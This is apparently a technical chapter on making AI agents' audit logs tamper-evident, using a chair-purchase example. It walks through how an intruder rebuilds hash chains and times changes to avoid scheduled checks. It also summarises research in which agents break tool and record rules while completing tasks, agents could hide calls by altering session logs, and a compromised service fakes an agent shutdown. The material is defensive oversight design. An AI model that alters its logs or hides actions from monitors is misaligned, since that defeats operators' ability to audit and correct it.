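The four records of the chair purchase show what a chain can and can't do. Real fingerprints are too long to follow by hand, so the example uses a toy hash function that treats the amount as the whole record. It calculates each fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the amount, and keeping the remainder after division by 997. For the first record, it uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

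Someone now changes record 2 from 1,920 euros to 920, so that the payment agent appears to have sent 1,000 euros more than the buyer asked for.

| Record | Original amount | Stored fingerprint | Amount after the change | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner requests the chairs | 1,920 | 923 | 1,920 | 923 |
| 2. Buyer requests payment | 1,920 | 623 | 920 | 620 |
| 3. Guardrail approves | 1,920 | 296 | 1,920 | 203 |
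| 4. Payment agent pays | 1,920 | 129 | 1,920 | 237 |

If the intruder changes only the amount, the checking program computes a fingerprint of 620 for record 2, but the file has 623. Every later fingerprint depends on it, so records 3 and 4 fail as well.

A more careful intruder also replaces 623 with 620. Record 2 now passes, and the first mismatch moves to record 3. The intruder replaces 296 with 203, then 129 with 237, and the whole chain is consistent again. Rebuilding the chain takes no secret knowledge, because anyone can compute a hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues needed about 48 microseconds to write and chain a record. At that speed, a program could rebuild a million records in under a minute.

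After the rebuild, the only evidence of the change is that the log ends in 237 instead of 129, and only someone who kept the old value can notice. Deleting record 4 is even easier for the intruder, because the other three records still form a valid chain, which ends in 296.

(The toy function has a further weakness that real ones avoid. Amounts of 1,920 and 923 euros give the same fingerprint, so an intruder could swap them freely. For SHA-256, the function that most of these systems use, nobody has found two inputs with the same fingerprint.)

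### Keys, and why the logger should erase them

A secret key prevents an intruder from rebuilding the chain with public information alone. For each record, the logger adds a tag that only someone with the key *K* can compute:

z_i = MAC_K(h_i)

MAC stands for message authentication code. Without the key, an agent that can edit the file can still write 620 next to record 2, but it can't produce the matching tag.

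The logger needs the key to write the next record, so the key is usually on the same machine as the log. An intruder who takes over that machine can use the key to forge the whole history. Digital signatures let outsiders check the log without knowing a secret, but they have the same weakness because the logger still has to hold the private key.

In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved this by giving every record its own key. Simplified slightly, the scheme works as follows:

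1. Before logging starts, the logging machine and a trusted machine share a first key, A_1.
2. The logger computes the tag of record *i* with the key A_i.
3. It computes the next key by hashing the current one: A_(i+1) = H(A_i).
4. It erases A_i for good.

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so an intruder who breaks in after record 4 finds only A_5 and can't compute A_2, the key needed to forge record 2. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier records forward integrity. The trusted machine still has A_1, so it can compute every later key and check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each record with a key derived from A_i, so the intruder can't read the earlier records either.

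Once an intruder breaks into the logging machine, they have the current key and can log anything. Cryptography can reveal that records were deleted, but it can't prevent the deletion. That takes a medium that can't be rewritten, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. If the logging machine has a constant, fast and reliable connection to the trusted machine, it can simply send each record there as it happens.

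The last of these limits matters most for a company today. In 1998 a smart card might have gone weeks without contacting its bank, but a purchasing agent on a company server is nearly always online. Immediately copying each record to a machine that the agents can't access is simpler than managing thousands of keys, and the copy survives if someone destroys the log. Erasing keys is still useful for agents on laptops or robots, and as a second protection when the connection fails.

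Even with forward integrity, an intruder can remove the last entries of a log undetected, as *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) points out. If an intruder deletes records 3 and 4, the tags on records 1 and 2 are still valid. Schneier and Kelsey end each log with a closing record, which an intruder can't forge at an earlier position because the key for that position no longer exists. But a log still in use has no closing record yet, so a shortened log may look like the log of a machine that crashed.

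Anyone who can check the log using a shared first key can also forge it. For example, a watchdog that keeps A_1 could compute all the later keys and rewrite the log. *EmLog* (2017) describes a later scheme, Logcrypt, that adds public-key cryptography so that third parties can verify records without the secret. This suits a watchdog better, because someone who stole its key couldn't use it to forge records.

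### Merkle trees

A chain is slow to check because an auditor may have to go through all the other records to confirm that one belongs to it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that this could take 800 megabytes of data for a log of 80 million events, whereas their own design needed 3 kilobytes.

It uses a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs. For the four records of the chair purchase:

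- a = H(r_1), b = H(r_2), c = H(r_3), d = H(r_4)
- e = H(a ‖ b), f = H(c ‖ d)
- root = H(e ‖ f)

A change to any record changes the root. If an auditor has the root and wants to confirm that the guardrail's approval, record 3, is in the log, the company sends the record with the fingerprints *d* and *e*. The auditor computes *c* from the record, *f* from *c* and *d*, and the root from *e* and *f*. If the result matches the auditor's root, the log contains that exact record. This check, called an inclusion proof, takes two fingerprints for four records and about 27 for 80 million, because each extra level doubles the number of records.

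The auditor never sees the other three records, which helps when logs contain private information. The company could prove to a supplier that it had approved a payment without revealing Maria's slipped disc.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains the shorter one unchanged. Suppose the auditor has Monday's root, which covers four records, and the log has eight records by Tuesday. Tuesday's root is then

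new root = H(old root ‖ g)

where *g* is the combined fingerprint of records 5 to 8. The company sends *g*, and the auditor repeats the calculation with the old root. If someone altered record 2 overnight, the company can't find any value of *g* that makes the numbers agree. When the lengths are less convenient than four and eight, the proof needs a few more fingerprints.

Certificate Transparency uses both proofs. Websites prove their identity to browsers with certificates, and the issuers record these in public logs so that a site's owner can discover a fraudulent one. According to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same method to agents' actions, these logs now protect billions of certificates.

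The tree makes checking efficient, but an intruder can rebuild it as easily as a chain. Crosby and Wallach assume that the logger is completely untrusted, so all the protection comes from the auditors. Whoever submits an event has to pass the resulting root to an auditor immediately, and at least one auditor has to be honest. Auditors also need to compare roots, since a dishonest logger might show each of them a different history. Tampering goes undetected if nobody asks for proofs, so the watchdog needs to check on a schedule.

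### Anchors

The rebuilt chain in the example ended in 237 instead of 129. To catch this, someone has to keep the number 129 where the intruder can't reach it.

A checkpoint is an authenticated statement of the log's length and latest fingerprint, here "4 records, 129". An anchor is a copy of the checkpoint that the party writing the log can't change. If the company's internal auditors receive the checkpoint on Monday evening, they can detect on Tuesday whether someone has rebuilt the log or cut it down to three records.

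An anchor protects only the log entries made before it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, ties the time between anchors to the risk. A high-risk system may anchor after every privileged action, and a simulator may anchor only at the end of a mission. If the purchasing company anchors once a day at five o'clock, someone who breaks in at a quarter to five can rewrite nearly all of that day's entries. The company could instead anchor after every payment above 1,000 euros, since such payments are probably few.

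The table shows which changes a check can detect when an intruder takes over the logging machine, alters old records and then recomputes whatever they can.

| Mechanism | Alter a record | Remove one from the middle | Cut off the end | Replace the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file | No | No | No | No |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree alone | Only if the intruder fails to recompute | Only if the intruder fails to recompute | No | No |
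| Chain with one fixed key | Only if the key is out of reach | Only if the key is out of reach | No | Only if the key is out of reach |
| Chain with erased keys | Yes | Yes | Only if logging continues or the log had a closing record | Yes |
| Chain or tree with an anchor | Yes, up to the last anchor | Yes, up to the last anchor | Yes, up to the last anchor | Yes, up to the last anchor |

These checks detect only changes made after the logger wrote a record. They don't detect records that were false when written or events that were never logged.

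In a multi-agent system, the logs can also anchor one another. Schneier and Kelsey suggested that each machine regularly record the other machines' latest fingerprints in its own log. In the purchasing system, the guardrail's log could hold the latest fingerprint from the payment agent's log, and vice versa. To change an old payment record, an intruder would then have to rewrite both logs. This adds almost no overhead, but it fails if one administrator account controls every log.

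Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five arrangements for a dispute between organisations, such as when the chair supplier's agent claims that the buyer ordered eighty chairs. They compare the arrangements by reasoning about trust, and they tested only the last one against having no anchor.

| Arrangement | What outsiders have to trust | What both sides must agree on first | Who can verify | Cost per record |
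|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The company that keeps the log | Not applicable | Only that company | None |
| Signed digest | The signing key | Whose keys to accept | Anyone with the public key | Negligible |
| Transparency log | Whoever runs that log | Which log to use | Anyone with a proof | Low |
| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use | Anyone with its certificate | Low |
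| Public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running | Nothing | Anyone with the record and its proof | Medium |

A signed digest is the weakest of the four kinds of anchor, because whoever has the signing key can sign a second version of the history. It helps only if the other party has already received the first version.

The "nothing" for the blockchain slightly understates its requirements. The researchers acknowledge that a verifier must know which blockchain account belongs to the company, and that the two sides must arrange how to hand over the records. The blockchain holds only fingerprints, so if the company loses the records, the anchor proves that a log existed but can't restore it.

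They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and for two firms that already share a trusted auditor, a transparency log or timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler. This seems right because the purchasing company mostly needs protection from its own agents and staff, and its auditors can provide that without a blockchain. If it expects to use the log in court, an outside timestamp may be worth the money. *Mandato* (2026), a system for checking agents' actions against signed mandates, can have its checkpoints stamped by a provider that meets the European Union's standard for qualified timestamps. EU law then presumes the checkpoints are intact.

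### Testing the Agent Flight Recorder

The Agent Flight Recorder combines most of these mechanisms. It chains the records, groups every hundred into a Merkle tree, and chains the roots of the trees:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t−1))

M_t is the root of batch *t*, and R_t is the 32-byte value that goes on the blockchain. Because each R_t depends on the previous one, a verifier will detect if a whole batch is missing.

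Bindschaedler and colleagues made changes at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 records and counted how many the checks detected:

| Change | No protection | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With blockchain anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show a second version of the history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

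The chain failed to detect a change at one position in ten, the last record. Each record stores the fingerprint of the one before it, so no later record can reveal a change to the last one. The tree detects this change because it covers every record in the batch. A second version of the history is internally consistent, so a verifier can detect it only by comparing it with an anchor.

These percentages overstate the protection offered by the methods in the middle two columns. An intruder who recomputed the later fingerprints would have passed the chain's check at every position, as in the four-record example, so the tests must have left those fingerprints unchanged. The same applies to the tree without an anchor. Only the last column gives much indication of how well a method would detect tampering by a competent intruder.

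### What the protection costs

The full system takes about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per record. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the increase was about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, part of which is due to the more detailed record. The paper's abstract gives the totals as the amount added, and Shah and Kathrotia repeat these numbers. About one record in a hundred took 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to finish and sign a batch, which a company can do in the background.

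Shah and Kathrotia measured their own records at 524 bytes on average, so a thousand transfers take up about half a megabyte. The records are small because they hold fingerprints and pointers, while the full text is stored separately. For agents that work by looking at a screen, keeping the screenshots can take gigabytes for the same number of transfers. Writing a record took between 12 and 22 microseconds for seven of the eight kinds of transfer. It took 82 microseconds for the summary of a long history, where the software has to compare the text before and after.

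Nian and colleagues report a much higher figure, a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call, but this covers a whole security check, including a network request, a scan for attacks and a policy decision as well as the signed log record. A language model typically takes far longer to respond, between 1 and 30 seconds.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that anchoring 100,000 records on a blockchain in batches of a hundred would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself, but $2.30 on one of the cheaper networks built on top of it. If the system logs one record per second, an intruder could rewrite at most the last 100 seconds of the log. Batches of ten would cut this to 10 seconds and cost about $23 on the cheaper network. The researchers measured the computing work on a test network and assumed the fees, which vary a lot.

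Cost is therefore a poor reason to keep a log in an ordinary file, and a buyer can reasonably ask how well a product's log would withstand tampering.

Nian and colleagues want developers to answer that question in advance. Their Auditability Card is a short form that would accompany an agent product. On it, developers would state which actions the system records, which phases of a run it covers, which policies someone can check from the log, how far responsibility can be traced, what protects the records from changes, and what happens if logs are missing. They filled in a partial card for Aegis, a security layer that some of them had built, and reported that it has no built-in way to recover if logs are missing.

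The card rates a log's protection from changes on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Aegis gets the top level because it signs its records. But a system that keeps its signing key on the same machine as the log would also qualify, and an intruder on that machine could sign a new history. A buyer should therefore also ask where the key is and who else holds a checkpoint.

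## Re-verifying the log on a schedule

A tamper-evident log reveals changes only when it is checked. If an intruder rebuilds the chain in March and the auditors don't compare it with their checkpoint until December, the false version goes undetected for nine months, and managers may use it to settle disputes. The watchdog therefore has to repeat the comparison on a schedule.

### The procedure

One check takes six steps:

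1. Fetch the latest anchor from the place where the auditors keep it, not from the machine that holds the log, and verify its signature. If a new anchor is overdue, raise an alarm.
2. Read the records in their original form, from the first to the last one that the anchor covers.
3. Recompute every fingerprint from the records themselves.
4. Compare the final fingerprint and the number of records with the anchor.
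5. Save the result in a store that no agent can change, along with the time, the anchor used and the range of records.
6. If anything differs, or the check can't finish, raise an alarm and keep a copy of the log as it stands.

For the chair purchase, the anchor is "4 records, 129", so the rebuilt chain that ends in 237 fails the check. A wrong fingerprint alone doesn't show what happened, but if the log has fewer records than the anchor lists, some are missing. The anchor's record count also marks where to stop checking against it if the log has since grown.

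Step 3 is necessary even though the file already contains a final fingerprint to compare with the anchor. If an intruder changes an amount but leaves the stored fingerprints alone, the file still ends in 129, and only recomputing the fingerprints reveals the change.

Step 2 requires the original form because a fingerprint depends on every byte. Many organisations copy their logs into a central analysis platform that reformats them on arrival. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns against this setup in its Logging Reference Architecture, an August 2026 guide for federal agencies. The platform's processed version can end up as the only lasting copy of an event, according to Help Net Security's account of the guide, *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*. A watchdog could then no longer recompute the original fingerprints. The guide also treats anything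 an AI model derives from a log as secondary to the original record, so a model's summary cannot replace the log in this check.

The saved results help an investigator date a change to the log. If a check of the whole log passed on Tuesday and failed on Wednesday, the change probably happened between the two checks.

### New records, the whole log, or a sample

The purchasing company writes so few records that its watchdog can reread all of them at every check. A larger company may have to choose how much to reread. If its agents write 100 records a second at 512 bytes each, a day's log holds 8.64 million records, or about 4.4 GB. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 48 microseconds per record for writing and chaining. At that rate, one processor would need about 7 minutes to recompute a day's log and about 42 hours to recompute a year's.

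Checking only new records takes the least work. The watchdog keeps the last fingerprint it verified, reads the records added since then, and recomputes up to the new anchor. With an anchor every ten minutes, it reads about 31 megabytes each time. But it never rechecks a record that has passed, so an intruder can change the record of a payment from last month, leave all the fingerprints unchanged, and pass every later check of this kind. Consistency proofs can have the same gap, because a server can build one from stored fingerprints without reading any old records.

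A full re-read detects that change if an anchor covers the record. Like a periodic check of the guardrail's settings, it misses a change that someone reverses before the next check. If the check runs every night, an employee could alter an approval on the morning an inspector reads the log and restore it by the evening. A full re-read also fails if the log server sends the watchdog an unaltered copy and shows everyone else the altered one, so the watchdog should read the log by the same route as the people who rely on it.

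The third option is to check a random sample. If *k* of *N* records are altered and the watchdog picks *s* records at random, the chance of finding at least one altered record is

1 − (1 − k/N)^s

Each pick misses the altered records with probability 1 − k/N, and all *s* picks have to miss for the change to go undetected. For one altered record in a million and a sample of 10,000, this gives

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

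or about 1%. (The formula allows the same record to come up twice. Without repeats, the chance is exactly 1%.) A sample of this size is much better at finding widespread changes. If someone has altered 300 records in the million, it finds at least one of them about 95% of the time. But hiding a single payment may take only one altered record, and sampling is nearly useless against that.

The formula also overstates the chance of detecting tampering in a plain hash chain. Suppose an intruder rewrites records 1 to 1,000, recomputes their fingerprints, and leaves the rest of the file alone. Every rewritten record now agrees with the fingerprints next to it, and only record 1,001 fails the check. The watchdog's chance of finding that one bad link is 1%, while the formula with *k* = 1,000 gives more than 99.99%. In a Merkle tree, an inclusion proof connects each sampled record to the anchored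 root, so any altered record in the sample fails. A company that plans to rely on samples should therefore use a tree.

The larger company could reasonably check new records at every anchor, reread the last few weeks every night, and reread the rest once a month. Several machines can share the monthly job, because checking one link requires only a record and the fingerprint before it. Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize ‘insight’ from cyber data logging* (2026) quotes CISA's guide as calling it "often unnecessary and unsustainable" to keep all data in expensive long-term storage, so much of a large log will probably sit in cheap storage that is slow to read. Sample checks are most useful between full re-reads of such an archive. The company should also run a full check before and after moving records there, since a faulty copy could otherwise go unnoticed until someone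 needs it.

### How long a change can go unnoticed

If the watchdog runs a full check every *T* minutes, a change made at a random moment goes undetected for *T*/2 minutes on average and *T* at most, plus the time the check takes. With hourly checks, the wait before the next check starts is 30 minutes on average and an hour at most. Finding a change by sampling takes much longer. If a daily sample has a 1% chance of finding an altered record, the average wait is about 100 days.

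An intruder who knows the schedule will make the change just after a check, which gives them nearly the full hour before the next one. If they restore the record before then, they escape detection. The watchdog can make this riskier by checking at unpredictable times. If checks are equally likely at every moment and average one an hour, a 40-minute change has a 1 − e^(−40/60) chance, or about 49%, of being in place during a check. However, some gaps will be longer than an hour, and there is no fixed maximum wait. A company can set a maximum by adding random checks to a fixed schedule.

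The time between anchors matters just as much. At 100 records a second with an anchor every ten minutes, the last anchor leaves up to 60,000 recent records uncovered, and about 30,000 on average. If an intruder alters one of these records and recomputes the chain, the next anchor will cover the false version, and no later check against the anchors will detect the change. Checking every minute helps only if the watchdog also stores each fingerprint it computes where the intruder can't reach it, which makes every check an anchor.

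*AuthGuard-R*, the robot design that anchors more often when the risk is higher, adds a link to its chain for each decision by its authorization gate:

L_i = H(L_(i−1) ‖ mission ‖ i ‖ a_i ‖ s_i ‖ t_i ‖ d_i ‖ e_i)

The link covers the mission's identifier, the position *i*, the proposed action *a*, the robot's state *s*, the time *t*, the decision *d* and a fingerprint *e* of the evidence. The evidence includes the mission's version, the source of each piece of information, the reason for the decision and the verdict of a separate safety check. The chain also includes refusals and requests for further approval, so after an anchor, nobody can secretly remove the refusals that came before a suspicious success. The paper proves that an efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of changing an anchored record undetected, assuming the hash function is sound, the anchor is safe and the gate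 recorded its decisions correctly.

Tying the interval to risk is sensible, but the company has to judge the risk well. A company that anchored the log only after large payments would miss a change to a supplier's bank details, which moves no money at the time but determines where later payments go.

### Checking before the agents act

A nightly check comes too late for records that the agents themselves use. If the planner keeps notes on suppliers and rereads them every morning, a false note can lead to a wrong payment before the watchdog runs.

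*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes LoopHarness, a system for agents that work through one task after another without supervision. Its memory-integrity guard protects the memory that an agent carries from one iteration to the next. The guard stores this memory as a hash chain with keyed tags. Each checkpoint covers the chain's length, its latest tag, and safety counters such as the number of suspicious irreversible actions so far.

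The guard verifies the memory at the start of a session and at the start of every iteration. If it finds tampering when the session starts, it returns to the last checkpoint that still verifies, or stops if there is none. If it finds tampering later, the loop stops. Returning to a checkpoint restores the memory but doesn't reset the counters, so an attacker can't erase a record of suspicious actions by forcing a rollback.

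The guard also checks each note's trust label, which tells the agent how far to trust the note. The system can lower a label automatically, but raising one requires a signed authorization. At each check, the guard looks for labels that were raised without one. In the purchasing system, this would detect someone relabelling a supplier's claim as company policy, even if they had bypassed the normal way of writing notes.

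The guarantee does not cover cutting off entries made after the last checkpoint. LoopHarness saves a checkpoint every iteration, so at most one iteration's entries are exposed.

Wu and colleagues tested the guard with 200 simulated runs of an attack they had designed to break the rule it enforces. The attack succeeded in 96% of runs without the guard and in none with it. Because they tested only their own attack, with one set of models and one random seed, the result is better evidence that the guard works as intended than that it would stop an unfamiliar attack. They also assumed that an attacker can't obtain the key or modify the harness. The guard therefore can't fully replace a watchdog on another machine, which could still compare the memory with an outside anchor after an intruder had taken over the harness.

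The watchdog should preserve a damaged audit log and leave any restoration to people. Rolling the log back to a checkpoint would be a mistake, because the records after the checkpoint may show what the intruder did. Rollback is better suited to an agent's memory, which only has to be safe to use.

Stopping the agents also has a drawback. LoopHarness keeps a risk score, and certain warning signs, including memory tampering, lock the score against falling for the rest of the session. In one test where the attacker aimed only to trigger this lock, none of the attacked runs finished all their tasks. The tested system had no secure way for an operator to release the lock. A disk fault that looked like tampering could presumably stop the agents too.

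### Mismatches without an intruder

Many failed checks will have innocent causes, and an intruder will want a change to the log to look like the result of one. For each innocent cause, the watchdog needs a description of the evidence that would support it and the evidence that it could not explain.

| Cause | What the check finds | Evidence for it | What it would not explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | An incomplete last record, or a few recent ones missing | A restart at that time in the hosting provider's records | A missing record that an anchor covers |
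| Clock error | Times out of order, or a payment after its approval expired | A measured clock error of the same size | A wrong fingerprint |
| Key change | Signatures that fail under the current key | A handover record signed with the old key | Old records signed again with the new key |
| Lawful deletion | A missing text whose fingerprint is still in the chain | A deletion order approved by two people | A missing text that no order covers |

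The entry for crashes holds only if the logger saves records to disk before it sends their anchor. Restoring an old backup can also remove anchored records, and it may make a used authorization valid again. *AuthGuard-R* warns that this can happen without a forged signature if its register of completed missions returns to an earlier state after a crash. In the purchasing system, the approval for the chairs could lose its "used" mark and cover a second payment of 1,920 euros. The paper's remedies are storage that survives crashes, a counter that can only go up, or a trusted checkpoint on another machine. After any restore, the watchdog should compare the log with the latest anchor before the agents resume work.

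Clock errors mostly affect the matching of payments to approvals. If an approval expires at 3:00 and the payment agent's clock is three minutes fast, a payment sent at 2:59 appears two minutes late. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026), the White House budget office memorandum behind CISA's guide, requires agencies to synchronise their clocks to a traceable time source. The watchdog should measure each machine's clock error continuously, because with a generous fixed allowance it would miss payments that really were late. Anchors provide a rough second check. If a record is missing from the log at the five o'clock anchor but present at the six o'clock one, it entered the log during that hour, whatever its timestamp.

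When the logger gets a new signing key, the watchdog has to keep the old public key to verify old records. The last record signed with the old key should identify the new one, and the company should anchor the log just before the change. Otherwise, an intruder could sign a rewritten history with their own key and pass that key off as a routine replacement. If the company is replacing a key because someone stole it, the thief could also have signed a record identifying a new key, so the watchdog can rely only on anchors from before the theft to tell which history is real.

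The company may have to delete a record such as Maria's diagnosis, but removing a record from the middle of a chain breaks the chain. If the chain holds only a fingerprint of the text, as in Shah and Kathrotia's format, the company can delete the text and leave the chain intact. The fingerprint should also cover a long random value that the company deletes with the text. Otherwise, anyone could test guesses such as "slipped disc" against the fingerprint.

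When records reach the end of their retention period, the company can delete a whole stretch of the log and keep that stretch's final fingerprint as the new starting value. Vought requires agencies to keep logs retrievable for at least a year, and at the memorandum's highest maturity level, retiring a log requires two separate approvals. In the purchasing company, one approval could come from the purchasing team and the other from the internal auditors. No agent should be able to order a deletion.

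A failed check should stay open until a person has compared the explanation with evidence from outside the logging machine. An intruder who can rewrite the log can probably also add a false note about a restart, but would find it harder to change the hosting provider's records. The system should not issue a new anchor while a mismatch is unexplained, because the altered version would then become the reference for every later check. If harmless crashes keep causing failed checks, the company should repair the logger rather than set the watchdog to ignore incomplete records, which would let an intruder remove records undetected.

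### Noticing that logging has degraded

If the payment agent's connection to the logger breaks at noon, the watchdog can keep reporting that the log is intact. Nobody has altered the records from the morning, so the fingerprints and the length match the last anchor, but the log contains nothing about the afternoon's payments.

CISA published its Logging Reference Architecture on August 20, 2026. It applies to federal civilian agencies, and CISA encourages other organisations to use it (Barmettler, 2026, *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*). Help Net Security reports that one of the architecture's checklists covers whether a logging plan works in practice. An agency has to ask whether its logs are usable, timely and detailed enough, whether their protections work, and whether it would notice if its logging got worse. The last question is easy to neglect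 because a failed logger produces fewer warnings, which can look like a day with few problems.

For the purchasing system, a watchdog could look for several signs of trouble:

- **Silence:** The payment agent's log has had no new records for longer than usual. A heartbeat record every minute makes this easy to distinguish from a slow afternoon.
- **Delay:** Records that used to arrive within seconds now take an hour.
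- **Missing detail:** More records than usual have an empty field for the approval or the policy version.
- **Missing sources:** An agent is running but has never sent a record.

ATO Pathways, an online catalogue of security requirements, requires a central log server to alert an administrator immediately if it loses contact with a machine it covers. Sources missing from the log are harder to find, because the watchdog needs a list of agents that does not come from the log. Even Vought's second-highest maturity level requires agencies to have searchable and retrievable logs for only 90% of the equipment in a system's inventory, and the inventory may leave out a tenth of the equipment. Helper agents that exist for a few minutes would be especially easy to miss.

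The memorandum is also vague about tampering. Agencies must reach that same level by early July 2027, and it requires them to encrypt their logs and have them "regularly hashed for veracity". The memorandum doesn't define "regularly" or require agencies to store the hashes away from the logs. An agency could apparently comply by keeping the hashes in the same folder as the log, where an intruder could alter the log and recompute the hashes to match.

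A company can test much of this with a harmless event whose correct record it already knows. Every hour, the watchdog could have the payment agent request, without approval, a payment of 1,001 euros to a test account. The guardrail should refuse it, and the refusal should appear in the log within a minute, with every field filled in. At the next anchor, the watchdog can confirm that the chain includes this record. The guardrail shouldn't be able to recognise the request as a test, because a broken guardrail might still handle a special test case correctly. The test account should belong to the company, in case the payment goes through.

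## Whether an intact log is true and complete

A log that passes every fingerprint check has integrity, meaning that nobody has changed its records since the logger wrote them. But the records may have been wrong from the start, and some events may never have reached the logger. An auditor who wants to rely on the log also has to check whether it is true and complete.

In the toy chain for the chair purchase, all four records have an amount of 1,920 euros, and the final fingerprint is 129. If the payment agent sends the supplier 2,920 euros but reports 1,920 to the logger, the chain still ends in 129 and matches the auditors' anchor, "4 records, 129", as it would if the bank had sent nothing.

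A log can also be incomplete even if every record in it is true. After the correct payment, the agent could send the supplier another 1,920 euros through a second bank connection that isn't linked to the logger. The record numbers would have no gap, because the logger numbers only the records it receives.

| Property | Meaning | A failure in the purchasing system | Evidence that can reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
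| Integrity | Nobody has changed the records since the logger wrote them | Someone changes 1,920 euros to 920 in record 2 | Fingerprints and an anchor |
| Truth | The records were correct when the logger wrote them | The log has a payment of 1,920 euros, but the bank sent 2,920 | The bank's record of that payment |
| Completeness | Every event that should have a record has one | The log lacks a second payment of 1,920 euros | The bank's full list of payments |

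A log can be false or incomplete without any dishonesty. For example, a payment tool may return "sent" for a transfer that the bank then rejects. Even if the harness writes the log, it will record "sent", because the harness depends on what the tool returns.

### Three months of missing records

OpenAI had an incomplete audit log for about three months without noticing. The log covered its API platform, which companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. OpenAI (2026) told customers that its engineers had split a large program into smaller services in November 2025, and that one new service lacked a setting it needed to publish audit records, so its events never reached the log. The gap affected 18 types of event, such as creating access keys and adding users.

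OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of audit records, and an unrelated fault had disrupted its other monitoring of the log. It learned of the problem from a customer in February 2026.

Engineers fixed the setting in a little over two hours, but they could restore only part of the missing history from other databases. They couldn't recover who had made each change, because no other system had stored that information. For some settings, they could reconstruct only the latest update. OpenAI has since added alerts for unexpected drops in each type of event, and is updating its databases to include details of who made each change, as a second source. It also suggested that customers consult their own identity and change-management logs for the missing period.

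A second source helps only with the facts it contains. The purchasing company could use the bank's records to recover the amount and date of a chair payment missing from its log, but not the name of the manager who approved it. The company should therefore work out where else it could find the information in each field of its log.

### Evidence that the agents do not write

To test whether a log is true and complete, a watchdog needs evidence from channels that the agents can't write to. In the purchasing system, it could use three:

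- **The receiving system's log:** The bank keeps its own list of transfers, with amounts and recipients. This is usually the best evidence of what happened, but it covers only that bank.
- **Network records:** The company's firewall can record that the payment agent's machine connected to a second bank at 2:05. If the connection is encrypted, the firewall doesn't see the amount.
- **Snapshots before and after a run:** If the company's account falls from 50,000 euros to 46,160 and the log lists one payment of 1,920, another 1,920 euros is unexplained. A refund of the same amount during the run would hide the discrepancy.

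Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built an auditing system, HarnessAudit, on the principle that evidence should not come from agents' reports about themselves. They tested it on 210 tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software engineering. In a typical task, four or five agents in different roles worked toward an ordinary goal, such as processing a refund.

Before each run, HarnessAudit sets up simulated services and rules about which tools each role may use, which records it may open and what it may tell the others. It collects tool calls, record accesses and messages between agents during the run, and takes snapshots of the environment before and after. It loads the scoring rules only after the run ends, so the agents never see them and can't adapt their behaviour to the test.

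The system scores rule-following separately for tools, records and information passed between agents. Each score is

S = 1 − min(1, 0.15 × minor violations + 0.30 × serious violations)

so four serious violations reduce it to zero. The average of the three scores is then multiplied by a second score that mostly reflects how much of the task the agents completed. A run in which agents finish the job by breaking many rules therefore scores badly overall.

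Completing a task was a poor sign that an agent had followed the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had the highest completion score of the ten combinations of model and harness, 0.82, but scored only 0.43 for following the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw scored 0.56 for completion and 0.77 for following the rules. It also had the best overall score, 0.41. (The paper's text gives the best score as 0.32, but its results table gives 0.41, which matches the formula applied to Gemini's component scores.) Newer models have replaced these, each task ran only once, and a language model did part of the scoring, so the ranking is less informative than the gap between completion and rule-following.

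Teams did worse than single agents. With several agents instead of one, the average score fell from 0.91 to 0.64 for tool use and from 0.85 to 0.63 for access to records. In an average task, more than half of the agents in a team broke at least one rule.

HarnessAudit's evidence is less independent than its design suggests. For Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, HarnessAudit reads tool calls from session logs that the harness itself writes. An agent that could alter its session log could hide a call from the audit. For two other frameworks, from OpenAI and Google, it puts its own wrapper around each tool and records every call as it happens, which leaves agents less opportunity to interfere.

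The snapshots would still reveal hidden calls that changed something, but not the others. Most combinations did worst on the rules about access to records, which an agent can break just by opening a file. The database looks the same afterwards, so the log of calls may be the only evidence. Liu and colleagues also flag any run with no tool calls and no final output, because its session log has probably gone missing. This check does not detect a log that lacks only one line.

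### Reconciliation step by step

Reconciliation means comparing the log with independent evidence, entry by entry and in both directions. For example, a monitor can look for each logged payment in the bank's records to find false entries, then look for each of the bank's payments in the log to find missing ones.

*Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines SAGA, a system in which a central service called the Provider keeps a register of users and agents and decides which agents may contact each other. SAGA's original design assumed that the Provider was honest. Laws et al. instead treated it as Byzantine, meaning that it could behave arbitrarily, for example by dropping requests or inventing results. They carried out 16 attacks from a compromised Provider. In one, a user asked the Provider to shut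 down an agent, and it confirmed the request without shutting the agent down.

Their monitor relies on two sources that the Provider can't alter. A trusted component in front of the Provider records every request and response, and the monitor gets the contents of the database separately. Each request has a unique identifier, which also appears on the database change that it causes. The monitor then works through both records in order:

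1. It takes the next request that the Provider reported as successful and looks for a database change with the same identifier. If none appears within a set time, it flags the request as suppressed.
2. If it passes other changes during the search, it flags them as injected, because no request explains them.
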